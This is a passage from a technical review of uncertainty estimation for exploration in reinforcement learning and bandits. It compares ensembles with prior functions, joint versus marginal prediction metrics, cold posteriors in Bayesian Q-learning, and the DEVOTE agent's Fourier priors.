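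VBE, whose estimate carries uncertainty back from later steps, therefore had little advantage over RND's novelty bonus, even though it had been far ahead on DeepSea. The scale of the bonus may have mattered more. All the agents used a scale of 10. When Wahab and colleagues reduced VBE's to 1, it improved enough to match RND on Gravitar, but on Pitfall it started well and then declined. The tests also left out epsilon-greedy, so they can't show whether the exploration methods helped at all on these games.

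Three runs per game are too few to detect small differences. If we compare two equally good agents by pairing their runs, the first agent has a one in eight chance of winning all three pairs on a given game, and a 55% chance of doing so on at least one of six games.

### Simulated robots and a model car

Robots have continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a motor. Large movements often carry a penalty, which can stop a greedy agent from exploring. In 2018, Osband and colleagues tested this with a pole attached to a cart. The pole starts out hanging down, and the agent earns a reward only while the pole is upright and the cart is near the centre. Each step spent moving the cart reduces the reward by 0.1. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, an agent that keeps moving can lose 100 points before it earns any reward, while an agent that stands still loses nothing.

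Only the ensemble with prior functions learned the task. DQN with epsilon-greedy, D4PG (a leading algorithm for continuous control at the time) and the ensemble without priors never earned a positive total reward. Even the ensemble with priors learned only to stand still when the scale of the priors was too small.

Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, tested whether such results extend to larger robots and camera images. Their agents learn a model that predicts the next state and estimates its own epistemic uncertainty, for example from the disagreement between several networks. The agent then plans with the average prediction and maximises the sum over time of

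reward + λ × uncertainty about the next state

where λ sets how much it explores. This is the reward bonus of MBIE-EB with a learned uncertainty in place of 1/√N. It also adds up deviations along the path, which overstates the total uncertainty if the errors are independent.

For models based on *Gaussian processes*, a statistical method that calculates its uncertainty exactly, Sukhija and colleagues prove that a suitable λ makes the planned total an upper bound on the true total with high probability. The regret over n episodes is then at most of order Γ^1.5 √n, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the robot's movements. An earlier optimistic method has a bound smaller by a factor of √Γ, but it has to search all plausible models for the most favourable one. In practice, Sukhija and colleagues adjust λ automatically during training instead of using the value from the proof.

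Sukhija and colleagues compared their method with H-UCRL, which carries out an approximate version of that search, on a pendulum and on Mountain Car. Both methods estimated uncertainty with Gaussian processes. The simpler method learned better, and H-UCRL needed about three times as much computation. The researchers think H-UCRL did worse because its search is hard to carry out well.

For the larger tasks, they added the bonus to three existing agents that learn models: MBPO for tasks where the agent receives positions and speeds, Dreamer for tasks where it receives images, and SIM-FSVGD for a radio-controlled car. The table shows their main results, based on the median of five seeds.

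| Task | Existing agent | Result without the bonus | Result with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car and cart-pole with sparse rewards | MBPO | Failed | Solved |
| Most control tasks from images | Dreamer | About the same | About the same |
| The Atari game Venture | Dreamer | No reward | Some reward |
| Cart-pole and spinning an object, with a cost for large actions | Dreamer | Failed | Much higher reward |
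| Parking a simulated car, frequent rewards | SIM-FSVGD | About the same | About the same |
| Parking a simulated car, very sparse rewards | SIM-FSVGD | Failed | Better |
| Parking a real model car, sparse rewards | SIM-FSVGD | Succeeded in one of five attempts | Learned the task |

In the parking task, the car had to drift into position. The agent with the bonus learned to do this in 20 real episodes. The agent without the bonus ended up not moving in its four failed attempts.

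The bonus helped much more when rewards were rare or actions were penalized than when the agent received frequent feedback. One of the MBPO baselines averaged the reward over all its models, which accounts for uncertainty but gives the agent no reason to reduce it. This agent failed on the sparse-reward tasks too. The experiments with Dreamer and the car compare the bonus only with agents without a bonus, so they don't show whether RND or a pseudo-count would have worked equally well.

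### What an ensemble changes besides exploration

An agent with an ensemble may score higher than one with epsilon-greedy for reasons other than better exploration. Replacing one network with ten also changes the data each network learns from and allows the final actions to be chosen by vote. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* separates some of these effects for Bootstrapped DQN.

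Lin and colleagues trained ten-member ensembles on 55 Atari games for 200 million frames, with five seeds, and trained single agents for the same number of frames. The members of an ensemble shared all their data but no layers. Lin and colleagues scored each ensemble in two ways, by picking one random member to act in each episode and by letting all ten vote on each action. Individual members did worse than a single agent. On most games where the ensemble still outperformed the single agent, the gain came mainly from voting.

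They also tested the ensemble on four simulated robots for a million steps with 30 seeds, averaging its members' actions to choose the final action. Individual members did worse than a single agent on three of the four robots.

The proposed cause is that each member produces only a tenth of its training data. To see why this could matter, suppose that one member in the arcade example estimates that the front machine pays 90% of the time, when the true rate is 50%. If it were in control, it would play the machine and soon correct its estimate. If the other nine always walk through the door, nine out of ten episodes do nothing to correct the error.

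Lin and colleagues tested this explanation with only two networks. An active network chose the actions in 90% of the episodes and a passive one in the remaining 10%, and both trained on the same data. The passive network performed far worse. The gap was about as large as the one between a single agent and an ensemble member, and the two gaps tended to be large in the same games. Because both networks had the same training data, poor exploration could not have caused the passive network's worse performance.

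The ensemble's members did better than the passive network, although they learned from nine other policies instead of one. This suggests that the ensemble's more varied data helped. The ensemble may therefore have explored well while the difficulty of learning from other members' actions hid the benefit, since a single score for the whole agent combines both effects.

Attempts to reduce the loss in performance also changed other parts of the agent. Storing more past experience helped on two of the simulated robots, but generally not on the Atari games tested. Using fewer ensemble members or sharing more layers improved the individual members, but also made them more alike and reduced what they gained from voting.

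A better remedy was to have each member also learn to predict the other members' Q-values. These predictions did not influence its actions, but they helped it learn more useful features. For Bootstrapped DQN, this increased the number of parameters by at most 5%. On a simulated humanoid, a similar change reduced the gap between individual members and a single agent from about 3,000 points to about 500. With voting or averaging, the improved ensembles also had the best overall results on both the Atari games and the robots, although the change was not meant to improve the estimate of uncertainty.

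The same problem may have affected Wahab and colleagues' Atari comparison. Their Bootstrapped DQN let one of its ten members act in each episode, while VBE had a single policy and used its ensemble only to compute a bonus. VBE may therefore have led partly because Bootstrapped DQN's members found it harder to learn from one another's actions, although they shared some layers, which should have reduced this difficulty. Scoring Bootstrapped DQN by a vote would not have made the comparison fairer, because voting can raise the score without improving exploration.

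## Does prediction quality go with better decisions?

We can't tell from a high game score whether the agent's uncertainty estimates were good. Some researchers therefore score the estimates on a prediction task first, then check whether the methods that predict well also make good decisions. Whether they do depends heavily on which predictions the researchers score.

### One unknown machine among many

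Suppose the arcade has 999 machines like A, which pay half the time, and one machine B, which either always pays or never pays. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to show that an agent with perfect marginal predictions can still explore badly. If the agent picks machines at random because it can't tell B from the rest, it makes an average of 999 plays on ordinary machines before it first tries B. If B always pays, the agent wins about 500 fewer tokens over those plays than it would have by playing B from the start.

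Joint predictions over two plays are enough to single out B, and exact Thompson sampling still loses only half a token on average. Visit counts help little because they all start at zero. An agent that tries the machines in random order, without repeats, needs about 500 plays to reach B.

A joint prediction can also cover the outcomes of several different choices. In another example from Wen and colleagues, a service recommends two films to a user of unknown type and succeeds if the user likes at least one. Half of the users like only the first film, and the other half like only the second. The third and fourth films each have a 62% chance of pleasing a random user. Judged one at a time, the third and fourth films look best, but recommending that pair fails more than 10% of the time, while recommending the first two almost never fails.

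### From prediction error to regret

Wen and colleagues also prove how accurate joint predictions have to be in a bandit. Before each play, the agent's model simulates τ plays of every machine. Their algorithm treats the simulated results as data, draws a set of payout rates from the posterior that these data imply, and plays the machine with the highest rate. With K machines and T plays, the expected regret is at most

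√(½ K T ln K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)) × T

Here ε is an upper limit on the error of the joint prediction, measured as a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the correct probability of an outcome and the probability the agent gave it. For two plays of B, the correct probability is 0.5 for two wins and 0.5 for two losses. An agent that multiplies marginal predictions gives each 0.25, so its error is ln 2 (about 0.69), even though its error for a single play is zero.

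The first term of the bound is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling. It is 339 tokens for ten machines and 10,000 plays, and it grows more slowly than the number of plays. The other two terms allow a constant loss on every play, one because τ simulated plays do not determine the payout rates exactly, and the other because the simulations come from an imperfect model. An ε of 0.01 allows a loss of 0.14 tokens per play, and reducing that loss to 0.01 requires an ε of 0.00005. With ten machines, the bound is also uninformative until τ exceeds 50, because no agent can lose more than one token per play. This is more than the two plays that were enough to identify B because the bound has to cover every possible prior.

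Accurate joint predictions ensure low regret in this algorithm, but an agent with inaccurate ones may still do well. The guarantee also requires the predictions to be accurate at every step, given the data the agent has collected by then, which is hard to check in advance. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) avoids this difficulty with a regret bound that depends on the model only through its prediction loss on offline data.

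### The Neural Testbed

Osband and colleagues built the Neural Testbed to measure joint predictions. In each task, a random neural network assigns each point in a plane a probability for each of two classes. The agent trains on between 1 and 1,000 labelled points, then predicts the labels of new points, either one at a time or ten together. Its error is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time from the true probabilities, so even an exact posterior would have some error.

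| Method | Prior function | Marginal error | Joint error, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | No | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | No | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | No | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference | No | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | Yes | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | Yes | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | No | 0.122 | 0.947 |

*Variational inference* approximates the posterior as closely as possible with a simple distribution, usually an independent normal distribution for each weight. A *hypermodel* generates a network's weights from a random index.

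All seven methods classify about 79% of the points correctly, and their marginal errors are almost the same. A single network can only multiply its ten separate predictions, so its joint error is roughly ten times its marginal error. A method can do better by representing the errors that the ten predictions share, but the plain ensemble and dropout barely do this. Adding prior functions to the ensemble greatly improves its joint predictions when training data are scarce, and the improvement grows with the number of points predicted together.

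### The correlation with regret

Osband and colleagues then used the same methods for Thompson sampling in bandits whose payout rates came from the same kind of random network. They left out Langevin sampling because it would have needed several orders of magnitude more computation than was feasible. In problems with 40, 200 and 1,000 actions, methods with lower joint error on the Testbed tended to have lower regret, but they found no such relation for marginal error.

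*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* repeated the test with six methods, replacing variational inference with the epinet, a small add-on network. Each of the 1,000 actions was a list of 100 random numbers, and each agent ran for 50,000 steps, with 30 seeds. The epinet had the lowest regret. The correlation with regret was −0.01 for marginal error (90% interval −0.23 to 0.21) and 0.73 for joint error (90% interval 0.65 to 0.81).

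The study also ran the six methods on bsuite, the set of small reinforcement learning tasks used in the whole-agent comparisons. Higher joint error on the Testbed again correlated with worse results, and marginal error again had no strong correlation with them. The methods differed most on DeepSea, where only the epinet and the ensemble with prior functions consistently solved large grids. The plain ensemble and dropout did about as well as an ordinary DQN. The hypermodel explored better than these but failed on the hardest tasks.

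### What the correlation can support

The correlation of −0.01 is weak evidence that marginal predictions don't matter. Osband and colleagues had tuned every method on a combination of marginal and joint error, which left the marginal errors nearly identical. Among the five of these methods in the table, marginal error ranges only from 0.128 to 0.130. Differences this small are mostly noise, and noise won't correlate with regret even if marginal accuracy is essential. Osband and colleagues had also tried weaker predictors, such as random forests, but left them out of the comparison, where they would have widened the range.

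The points behind the 0.73 correlation are not independent, because the plot shows each of the six methods several times, once for each random seed. With only six independent points and the same correlation, the standard formula would give a 90% interval from about −0.02 to 0.95. The correlation between the six methods' averages would probably be higher than 0.73, because averaging reduces noise, but six methods are still very few.

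The six methods also fall into two groups. The hypermodel, the ensemble with prior functions and the epinet have both prior functions and good joint predictions, while the single network, the plain ensemble and dropout have neither. Anything else that prior functions improve would therefore correlate with joint error across these methods, even if the joint predictions didn't cause the improvement. The study's appendix describes prior functions as "crucial" to the ensemble's performance on exploration tasks.

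Langevin sampling could have helped separate the two explanations. It had the best joint predictions on the Testbed without a prior function, but it is missing from the bandit results. The hypermodel gives a little evidence for a real link, since it has a prior function but came between the two groups in both joint prediction and exploration on bsuite.

The priors also matched the tasks unusually well. On the Testbed, Osband and colleagues drew the ensemble's prior functions and the epinet's prior network from the exact distribution that generated the tasks. The bandits used the same type of generator. These methods therefore started with an accurate description of a typical task, which an agent in an Atari game doesn't have.

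Osband and colleagues checked whether the results depended on the generator. They changed its activation function and width without retuning the agents, and the ranking on joint error and regret stayed much the same, though the marginal rankings sometimes reversed. But all of these generators were small random networks. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023), which applied the Testbed to another method, describes its tasks as small-scale and artificial, meant to provide a "sanity check".

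The bsuite tasks do not come from random networks, so they are a better test of whether the result generalises. But the study compared bsuite scores with prediction errors from the Testbed, and did not measure how well each agent predicted rewards or values on DeepSea. The result therefore supports using the Testbed to screen methods, but is much weaker evidence that better joint predictions on a task cause better exploration on that task.

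### When the correlation disappears within a method

*On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization* (Foldager, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) shows that a correlation across methods can be misleading. *Bayesian optimisation* searches for the lowest point of a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate, and uses a model's predictions and uncertainty to choose where to look next. The study compared four types of model, with 1,000 runs each on artificial functions of one to ten variables, and measured their *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of results fall inside its 80% intervals, and so on for other percentages. This is a marginal measure, because it checks one prediction at a time.

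Across all runs, calibration error and final regret had a correlation of 0.28. The correlation was close to zero within Gaussian processes (0.02), deep ensembles (0.07) and random forests (−0.04). Within Bayesian neural networks it was −0.23, so worse calibration went with slightly lower regret. Most of the overall correlation seems to come from the Bayesian networks, which had by far the worst calibration and did worse than random search. The type of model apparently affected both calibration and regret.

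Foldager and colleagues also adjusted the models' uncertainties during the search to improve their calibration. For Gaussian processes, calibration error on the artificial functions fell from 0.017 to 0.012, but total regret rose from 6.8 to 8.9. A likely reason is that the search provides too few data points to estimate calibration. With 20 points, even a perfect model's 50% interval will typically appear off by 11 percentage points. They also multiplied the uncertainties by a constant. Moderate changes had little effect on regret, but it rose quickly once calibration became very poor.

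*Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) reports the opposite result for recalibration. Its method kept updating the correction as new data arrived and, averaged over only five runs, found lower minima on standard test functions than the uncorrected model. Foldager and colleagues' experiment was much larger and deserves more weight, but the two studies also used different correction methods.

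An average score can also hide a single error that changes the decision. *D-JEPA* (2026) proves that predictions can be nearly perfect on average and rank the options almost correctly, yet still produce a fixed loss by putting the second-best option first.

### Good predictions offline, poor choices online

In *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) compared many methods for approximating a posterior by using each one for Thompson sampling. Several of the methods had done well in earlier work on supervised learning, where the training data are fixed, but the paper did not include scores for their predictions. The tasks were *contextual bandits*, in which the agent sees some information before each choice. Most tasks came from real data, such as descriptions of mushrooms or census records. The researchers ran each task 50 times.

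Many methods with a good record in supervised learning did poorly. Variational inference ranked in the bottom half on average. An ordinary network with epsilon-greedy exploration did better, and exact Bayesian linear regression did better still, even though some tasks were clearly nonlinear. On some tasks, the randomness of training a network provided enough exploration by itself.

Riquelme and colleagues investigated why variational inference failed by applying it to a linear model, for which they could also calculate the exact solution. Training longer before each decision reduced regret, but never to the level achieved with the exact solution. The amount of training mattered far more than the difference between the variational solution and the true posterior. In supervised learning, researchers can train until the estimate converges, but an online agent has to act before then, so an offline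 prediction score may describe a better estimate than the agent will ever use.

The agent's choices also affect its later data. Suppose an early error makes it repeat one inferior action. After a thousand plays, its beliefs about that action will be accurate, and its beliefs about the others will still be close to the prior. An exact posterior given the same data would be much the same, so the approximation is now good by this measure, but the agent has already lost a lot of reward. This does not contradict Wen and colleagues' bound, which requires accurate predictions from the first step onwards.

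### Errors that do no harm

Two simplified posteriors for a linear model show that the kind of error can matter more than its size. In the earlier example, an agent played the action (0.71, 0.71) 99 times, so it knows the sum of two weights well but not their difference. To save computation, it could keep only the diagonal of either the covariance matrix or its inverse. The table shows the resulting standard deviations.

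| Posterior | Each weight | Familiar action (0.71, 0.71) | Untried action (0.71, −0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Diagonal of the covariance | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Diagonal of the inverse | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The covariance version gives the exact uncertainty of each weight but omits the correlations between weights, so the agent remains very unsure about an action it has played 99 times. The inverse version, like the diagonal formula in epistemic value estimation, makes the agent overconfident about the untried action.

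In a simulation with 20 arms, Riquelme and colleagues found that the covariance version had very high regret once there were 30 features, because it over-explored in many directions at once. The inverse version had lower regret than the exact posterior. On the real-data tasks, among versions that also learned the noise level, the exact posterior had an average rank of 13.9, the inverse version 14.3 and the covariance version 33.1. Choosing at random came last, at 51.

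The covariance version supports the case for joint predictions, since it has the right marginal uncertainty about each weight but makes poor decisions. But the inverse version makes good decisions even though its joint predictions are also poor. Its overconfidence about untried directions probably did little harm here because new contexts kept arriving from many directions, whatever the agent chose. In DeepSea, where the agent has to seek out unfamiliar states itself, the same error could make the agent fail.

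Riquelme and colleagues designed the *wheel bandit* to make exploration necessary. Each context is a random point in a disc of radius 1. One action gives a reward of about 1.2 everywhere. The other four give about 1.0, except near the rim, where one of them gives 50. The best action near the rim depends on the quarter of the disc. If the rim starts at a radius of 0.95, only about 10% of contexts offer the large reward. An exact linear posterior on a network's last layer was probably the best method, with regret almost ten times lower than that of greedy networks. A bootstrapped ensemble did about as badly as a greedy network, perhaps because its members agreed. The ensemble had no prior functions, so its failure fits the later results on DeepSea.

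### A simpler estimate on the same tasks

Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Deep Bandits Show-Off*, reran these benchmarks with a much cruder uncertainty estimate. For each action, they divide the network's mean squared error on past rewards by the number of times the agent has chosen the action, and use the result as a variance. An action with 100 plays and a typical error of 0.5 gets a standard deviation of 0.5/√100 = 0.05. This is essentially a count bonus scaled by prediction error. It is the same for every context, and the agent samples each action's value independently, so the estimate contains no information about shared errors.

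One of their versions had the lowest regret on each of the seven real-data tasks. The last-layer posterior had 32% more regret on average than the neural version that samples values, and took more than ten times as long to run. The table compares the two studies on the five tasks with full results in both. Regret is shown as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random.

| Method | Study | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester |
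|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy network | Riquelme and colleagues | 5.0 | 2.1 | 27.4 | 12.4 | 69.7 |
| Epsilon-greedy network | Zhu and Rigotti | 26.7 | 40.2 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 93.2 |
| Last-layer posterior | Riquelme and colleagues | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 75.4 |
| Last-layer posterior | Zhu and Rigotti | 2.7 | 1.3 | 29.2 | 10.2 | 69.5 |
| Error divided by count, sampled | Zhu and Rigotti | 2.2 | 0.6 | 27.5 | 5.6 | 61.0 |

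The results for the last-layer posterior are similar in both studies, so the cruder estimate's lead over it looks real. Epsilon-greedy did far worse in the rerun than in the older study, so its poor result there is hard to trust. On Covertype, the older epsilon-greedy result matches the new method's. Evidently, results can vary more between two groups' implementations of the same simple baseline than between uncertainty estimates.

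The cruder estimate also did well on the wheel bandit. Its neural sampling version had the lowest regret over a wide range of difficulty. The last-layer posterior began to overtake it only when the rim started at a radius of 0.99, where about 2% of contexts offer the large reward. Even there, a linear model with the cruder estimate did best. The wheel has only five actions, though, and the agent sees the result of each choice immediately. Zhu and Rigotti tested their method only on bandits, which do not require deep exploration.

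## Experiments that change only the uncertainty estimate

Two recent studies with neural networks each varied one agent's uncertainty estimate, one part at a time, and observed the effect on what the agent learned. The first aimed to make the agent's posterior more accurate, and the second aimed to make its uncertainty a more useful signal for exploration.

### Posterior temperature

To compute a posterior over a network's weights, we multiply the prior probability of the weights by their *likelihood*, the probability they give to the data. The *temperature* T sets how concentrated the result is:

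tempered posterior ∝ (likelihood × prior)^(1/T)

With T = 1, this is the ordinary posterior. Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on the weights that fit best, and at T = 0 only the most probable weights remain.

For the arm with normally distributed rewards, the temperature T multiplies the variance of the estimated mean but leaves the mean unchanged. After nine plays, the standard deviation is 0.32 at T = 1 and 0.10 at T = 0.1. At T = 1, the agent would need 99 plays to become that certain.

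If the prior and the likelihood are correct, T = 1 should give the best predictions on average. But Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that an image classifier and a text classifier both predicted better at temperatures below 1, which is called the *cold posterior effect*. At T = 1, both classifiers did worse than a single network trained in the usual way.

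Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler and concluded that it was accurate. They also generated artificial data from networks drawn from the prior, which made the assumptions correct by design, and T = 1 was best on that data. These results suggest that incorrect assumptions cause the problem on real data.

### Colder Q-learning agents

In reinforcement learning, lowering the temperature should be riskier, because an overconfident agent may stop exploring too early. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) tested this with a Bayesian version of Q-learning. The agent has ten networks, each taking its own random walk through the possible weights, as in the samplers described earlier. It explores by Thompson sampling, following one network for several steps before drawing another. It assumes a normal prior on each weight and normally distributed errors in its value estimates.

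The agent was tuned at T = 1 on Breakout, a game from MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games. The temperature was then lowered with all other settings unchanged. Across 50 seeds on four games, lower temperatures went with higher scores, even on Breakout, where the tuning should have favoured T = 1.

More surprisingly, the same happened on DeepSea, which is difficult only because it requires exploration. The agent at T = 0 did better than the one at T = 1 after 200,000 episodes, over 40 seeds.

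### Testing the prior and the error model

Van der Vaart and colleagues investigated whether the two assumptions were the cause. To test the prior, they trained ordinary Q-learning agents on 18 tasks and collected the weights of one hidden layer. Very large weights were more common than they would be under a normal distribution. A *Laplace distribution*, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, fitted much better. The probability of a weight more than four standard deviations from the mean is 0.006% under a normal distribution and 0.35% under a Laplace distribution.

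This test is informative but indirect. The weights that ordinary training tends to produce depend partly on the starting weights and the training algorithm. And a distribution that fits individual weights well may still imply an odd distribution over whole Q-functions.

The likelihood describes the *temporal-difference error*, which is the current estimate of an action's value minus the sum of the reward and the discounted value of what follows. Even an agent whose value estimates are exact has nonzero errors when outcomes are random. In the arcade, the second machine has a value of 0.8 and pays 1 or 0, so the error is −0.2 on 80% of plays and 0.8 on the rest. The error for walking through the door is always zero, so no single normal curve describes the errors of both actions.

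On 19 tasks, the researchers compared 8,192 of these errors from trained agents with the best-fitting normal distribution and with a logistic distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails. Both distributions failed a statistical test on every task. With that many errors, the test for normality rejects a distribution if its cumulative probabilities are off by about one percentage point anywhere, so failing it may reflect only a small mismatch. A bigger problem is that the errors had very different shapes on different tasks, even after rescaling, so a single distribution is unlikely to fit them all.

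### Better priors helped, better error models did not

The researchers then replaced the normal prior with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation, a one-line code change. They also tried a learned prior, fitted separately to each layer's weights from tasks outside MinAtar. They did not retune either agent's other settings.

Over 30 seeds, the Laplace prior clearly improved the scores at T = 1, and the learned prior improved them further. On three of the four games, the learned prior almost closed the gap between T = 1 and T = 0. It had little effect at T = 0, so it didn't just improve training in general. This is fairly good evidence that a more suitable prior improves a Bayesian agent, but the improvement mostly raised the agent's scores to match those of a simpler agent that ignores the posterior's spread.

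To test whether a more accurate likelihood would help, the researchers took an agent that had already learned each game, fitted a distribution to its errors, and gave this error model to a new agent. This isn't a practical method, since it needs a trained agent first. Over 10 seeds, the agent at T = 1 now beat the one at T = 0 on three games. However, both scored much lower than the agents with only a learned prior, and on the fourth game, Asterix, neither learned anything.

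Van der Vaart and colleagues had expected trouble because the likelihood is also the training loss, and the fitted distributions had sharp peaks, which make training unstable. For a normal error model with standard deviation σ, an error of e produces a loss gradient of size e/σ² with respect to the estimate. An error of 1 therefore produces a gradient of about 3 if σ is 0.56, the tuned value for MinAtar, and 400 if σ is 0.05. Errors also vary much more early in training than at the end, so a model fitted to a fully trained agent's errors is wrong for an agent that has just started training.

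The paper concludes that likelihoods close to the true distribution remove the cold posterior effect. This holds for the agents' ranking, but the gap closed because the T = 0 agent got much worse, not because the T = 1 agent got better.

The benefit of a better prior may also depend on the method used to approximate the posterior. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared four kinds of prior, including normal and Laplace, on three image datasets. The kind of prior made little difference, while the approximation method and the temperature mattered much more. The study used approximations that scale to large networks, such as variational inference and small ensembles, and only three seeds. Perhaps a prior matters only if the approximation is good enough to reflect it, but nobody has run both kinds of test on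 the same Q-learning agent.

### Why the result does not make uncertainty useless

The temperature experiment compares two sources of disagreement between networks and has no agent that lacks both, so it isn't evidence against uncertainty estimates. Even at T = 0, the agent has ten networks with different starting weights and explores by following one of them at a time. In the image experiments by Wenzel and colleagues, the average of several networks at T = 0.0001 also beat a single ordinary network, so even at a very low temperature, using several networks kept some of its benefit.

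The posterior at T = 1 does not necessarily have the right amount of uncertainty either. DeepSea is deterministic in most versions, so one visit reveals everything about a move. The agent assumed that errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, so, ignoring the prior, its uncertainty would be 0.1 after one visit and would take 100 visits to fall to 0.01. At T = 0.01, it falls to 0.01 after one visit. Cooling understates the uncertainty that the formula gives, but here the result is closer to what the agent's data justify.

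*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) makes this argument more generally. If we believe our model is wrong, a tempered posterior may represent our beliefs better than the standard one. Tempering can also correct for errors in approximating the posterior. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 result that a common form of variational inference can overestimate the variance of predictions, which a lower temperature offsets.

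*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that tempered posteriors are ordinary posteriors for a different prior and likelihood. For example, with a normal prior and normal errors, lowering the temperature T to 0.1 is the same as dividing both variances by ten. For the MinAtar agent, this reduces the standard deviation of the errors from 0.56 to 0.18 and that of the prior from 1.68 to 0.53.

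Both new values lie inside the ranges that van der Vaart and colleagues searched when they tuned the agent at T = 1. The search could therefore have found the colder, better posterior, but its 90 trials did not. Either the search missed it or the sampler behaves differently at those settings, and in both cases the result is partly due to tuning.

A wide posterior can also lower the score without affecting what the agent discovers. The agent acts on sampled networks throughout training, so noise in the weights makes it play worse. If the noise caused a wrong move on 5% of steps, an agent that had already found the treasure on a 30 × 30 DeepSea grid would complete the route in only 21% of its attempts (0.95³⁰). With wrong moves on 1% of steps, it would complete the route in 74%. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of worse exploration.

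In his dissertation, *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Vaart (2026) concludes that Bayesian agents of this type rarely do better than their non-Bayesian counterparts. He blames the assumptions about priors and errors, and recommends measuring the quality of the posterior separately from the agent's performance. He also suggests that Bayesian methods may suit agents that learn a model of the environment. These agents predict the next state and reward, and it is easier to choose a realistic likelihood for those predictions than for temporal-difference errors.

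### Uncertainty that disappears between data points

In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) argue that value-based uncertainty is a sound basis for exploration but that neural networks tend to degrade it in three ways. They tested a remedy for each and combined the remedies in an agent called DEVOTE.

The first failure concerns the fixed random network g, which keeps predictions apart where there are no data. Researchers usually use an ordinary random ReLU network for g, which is nearly a straight line over a limited range of inputs. Because two points determine a straight line, training that cancels g at two places may also cancel it everywhere between them, although the agent has never been there.

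DEVOTE instead uses a sum of many cosine waves with random frequencies and starting points, which the paper calls a *randomised Fourier network*. A *length scale* ℓ sets how quickly the function changes. The correlation between its values at two inputs a distance d apart is approximately

e^(−d²/2ℓ²)

Suppose there are data at x = 0 and x = 4, and g has a standard deviation of 1. If the trained network generalises the same way as g, the uncertainty left at x = 2 is 0.98 for ℓ = 1 and 0.17 for ℓ = 4. If g were a straight line, it would be zero. The length scale therefore sets how far knowledge is assumed to carry over from the data, an assumption that is hard to infer from random ReLU weights.

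The researchers tested this on eight standard prediction datasets. They sorted each dataset by one input and hid the middle third during training. They then measured how often the model gave a badly predicted point from the hidden part a higher uncertainty than a familiar point, and the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error. They repeated the correlation test on artificial functions with training data in three clusters.

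| Model | Hidden point ranked as more uncertain | Correlation with error | Correlation with error, artificial functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 73% | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary random prior | 75% | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Fourier prior, ℓ = 0.25 | 84% | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Fourier prior, ℓ = 0.5 | 80% | 0.19 | 0.68 |

The Fourier prior was the best at recognising unfamiliar inputs, but on the real datasets the plain ensemble's uncertainty followed the size of its errors more closely. The Fourier prior's clear win on the artificial functions is less impressive because they were generated from the same kind of smooth random function that the prior imitates. The prior therefore gives a better estimate of where data are missing, but not of error in general. Knowing where data are missing may be more useful for exploration.

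### Prior noise in the learning targets

The second failure appears when the prediction is a Q-value. An ordinary agent with a prior function learns a network f so that f + g is its Q-function. If we move g to the other side of the equation, f is learning from the altered reward

r + γ g(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. In the arcade, suppose that g is 0.3 for the door and 0.8 for the machine behind it. Walking through the door earns nothing, but f has to learn as if it earned 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.42. Each random g adds a different amount. With an exact table this would do no harm, because adding g back removes it again. A neural network has to fit this noise with limited training, and the errors spread to earlier states because it learns from its own predictions.

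DEVOTE splits the Q-function into separate parts, each with its own target:

Q(s, a, z) = b(s, a) + g(s, a, z) + c(s, a, z) + h(s, a, z)

As in an epistemic neural network, z is a random index, and here it selects one of eight random functions g.

| Network | Purpose | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| b | Average value | r + γ b(s′, a′) |
| c | Cancels the prior where there are data | −g(s, a, z) |
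| h | Carries later uncertainty back | γ (g + c + h)(s′, a′, z) |

Only b learns from the reward. The sum g + c, called the *residual*, is close to zero for familiar actions and stays large for unfamiliar ones. If the door is familiar but the agent has never played the machine, the residual is about 0 for the door and 0.8 for the machine, and h gives the door a value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

If the networks could fit their targets perfectly, splitting the loss this way would lead to the same Q-function as before, so any benefit must come from easier training. To measure this benefit, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a partly trained policy for a simulated pole on a cart and trained only the value networks, with three seeds. The policy was the same for both losses, so differences in exploration could not affect the result.

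At every length scale tested, uncertainty identified rarely visited states better and tracked the true value errors more closely with the separate losses than with the joint loss. With the joint loss, uncertainty was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar states. On Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the separate losses helped only at length scales of 2.5 or more, and the joint loss badly overestimated the policy's value at short length scales.

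### Networks that stop adapting

An exploring agent's target also changes during training. Once the agent has visited a region, the bonus there disappears, and the agent has to change its behaviour to reach the next region. Neural networks that train for a long time on changing targets can lose the ability to adapt. One sign of this is a growing share of *dormant* units, which hardly respond to any input.

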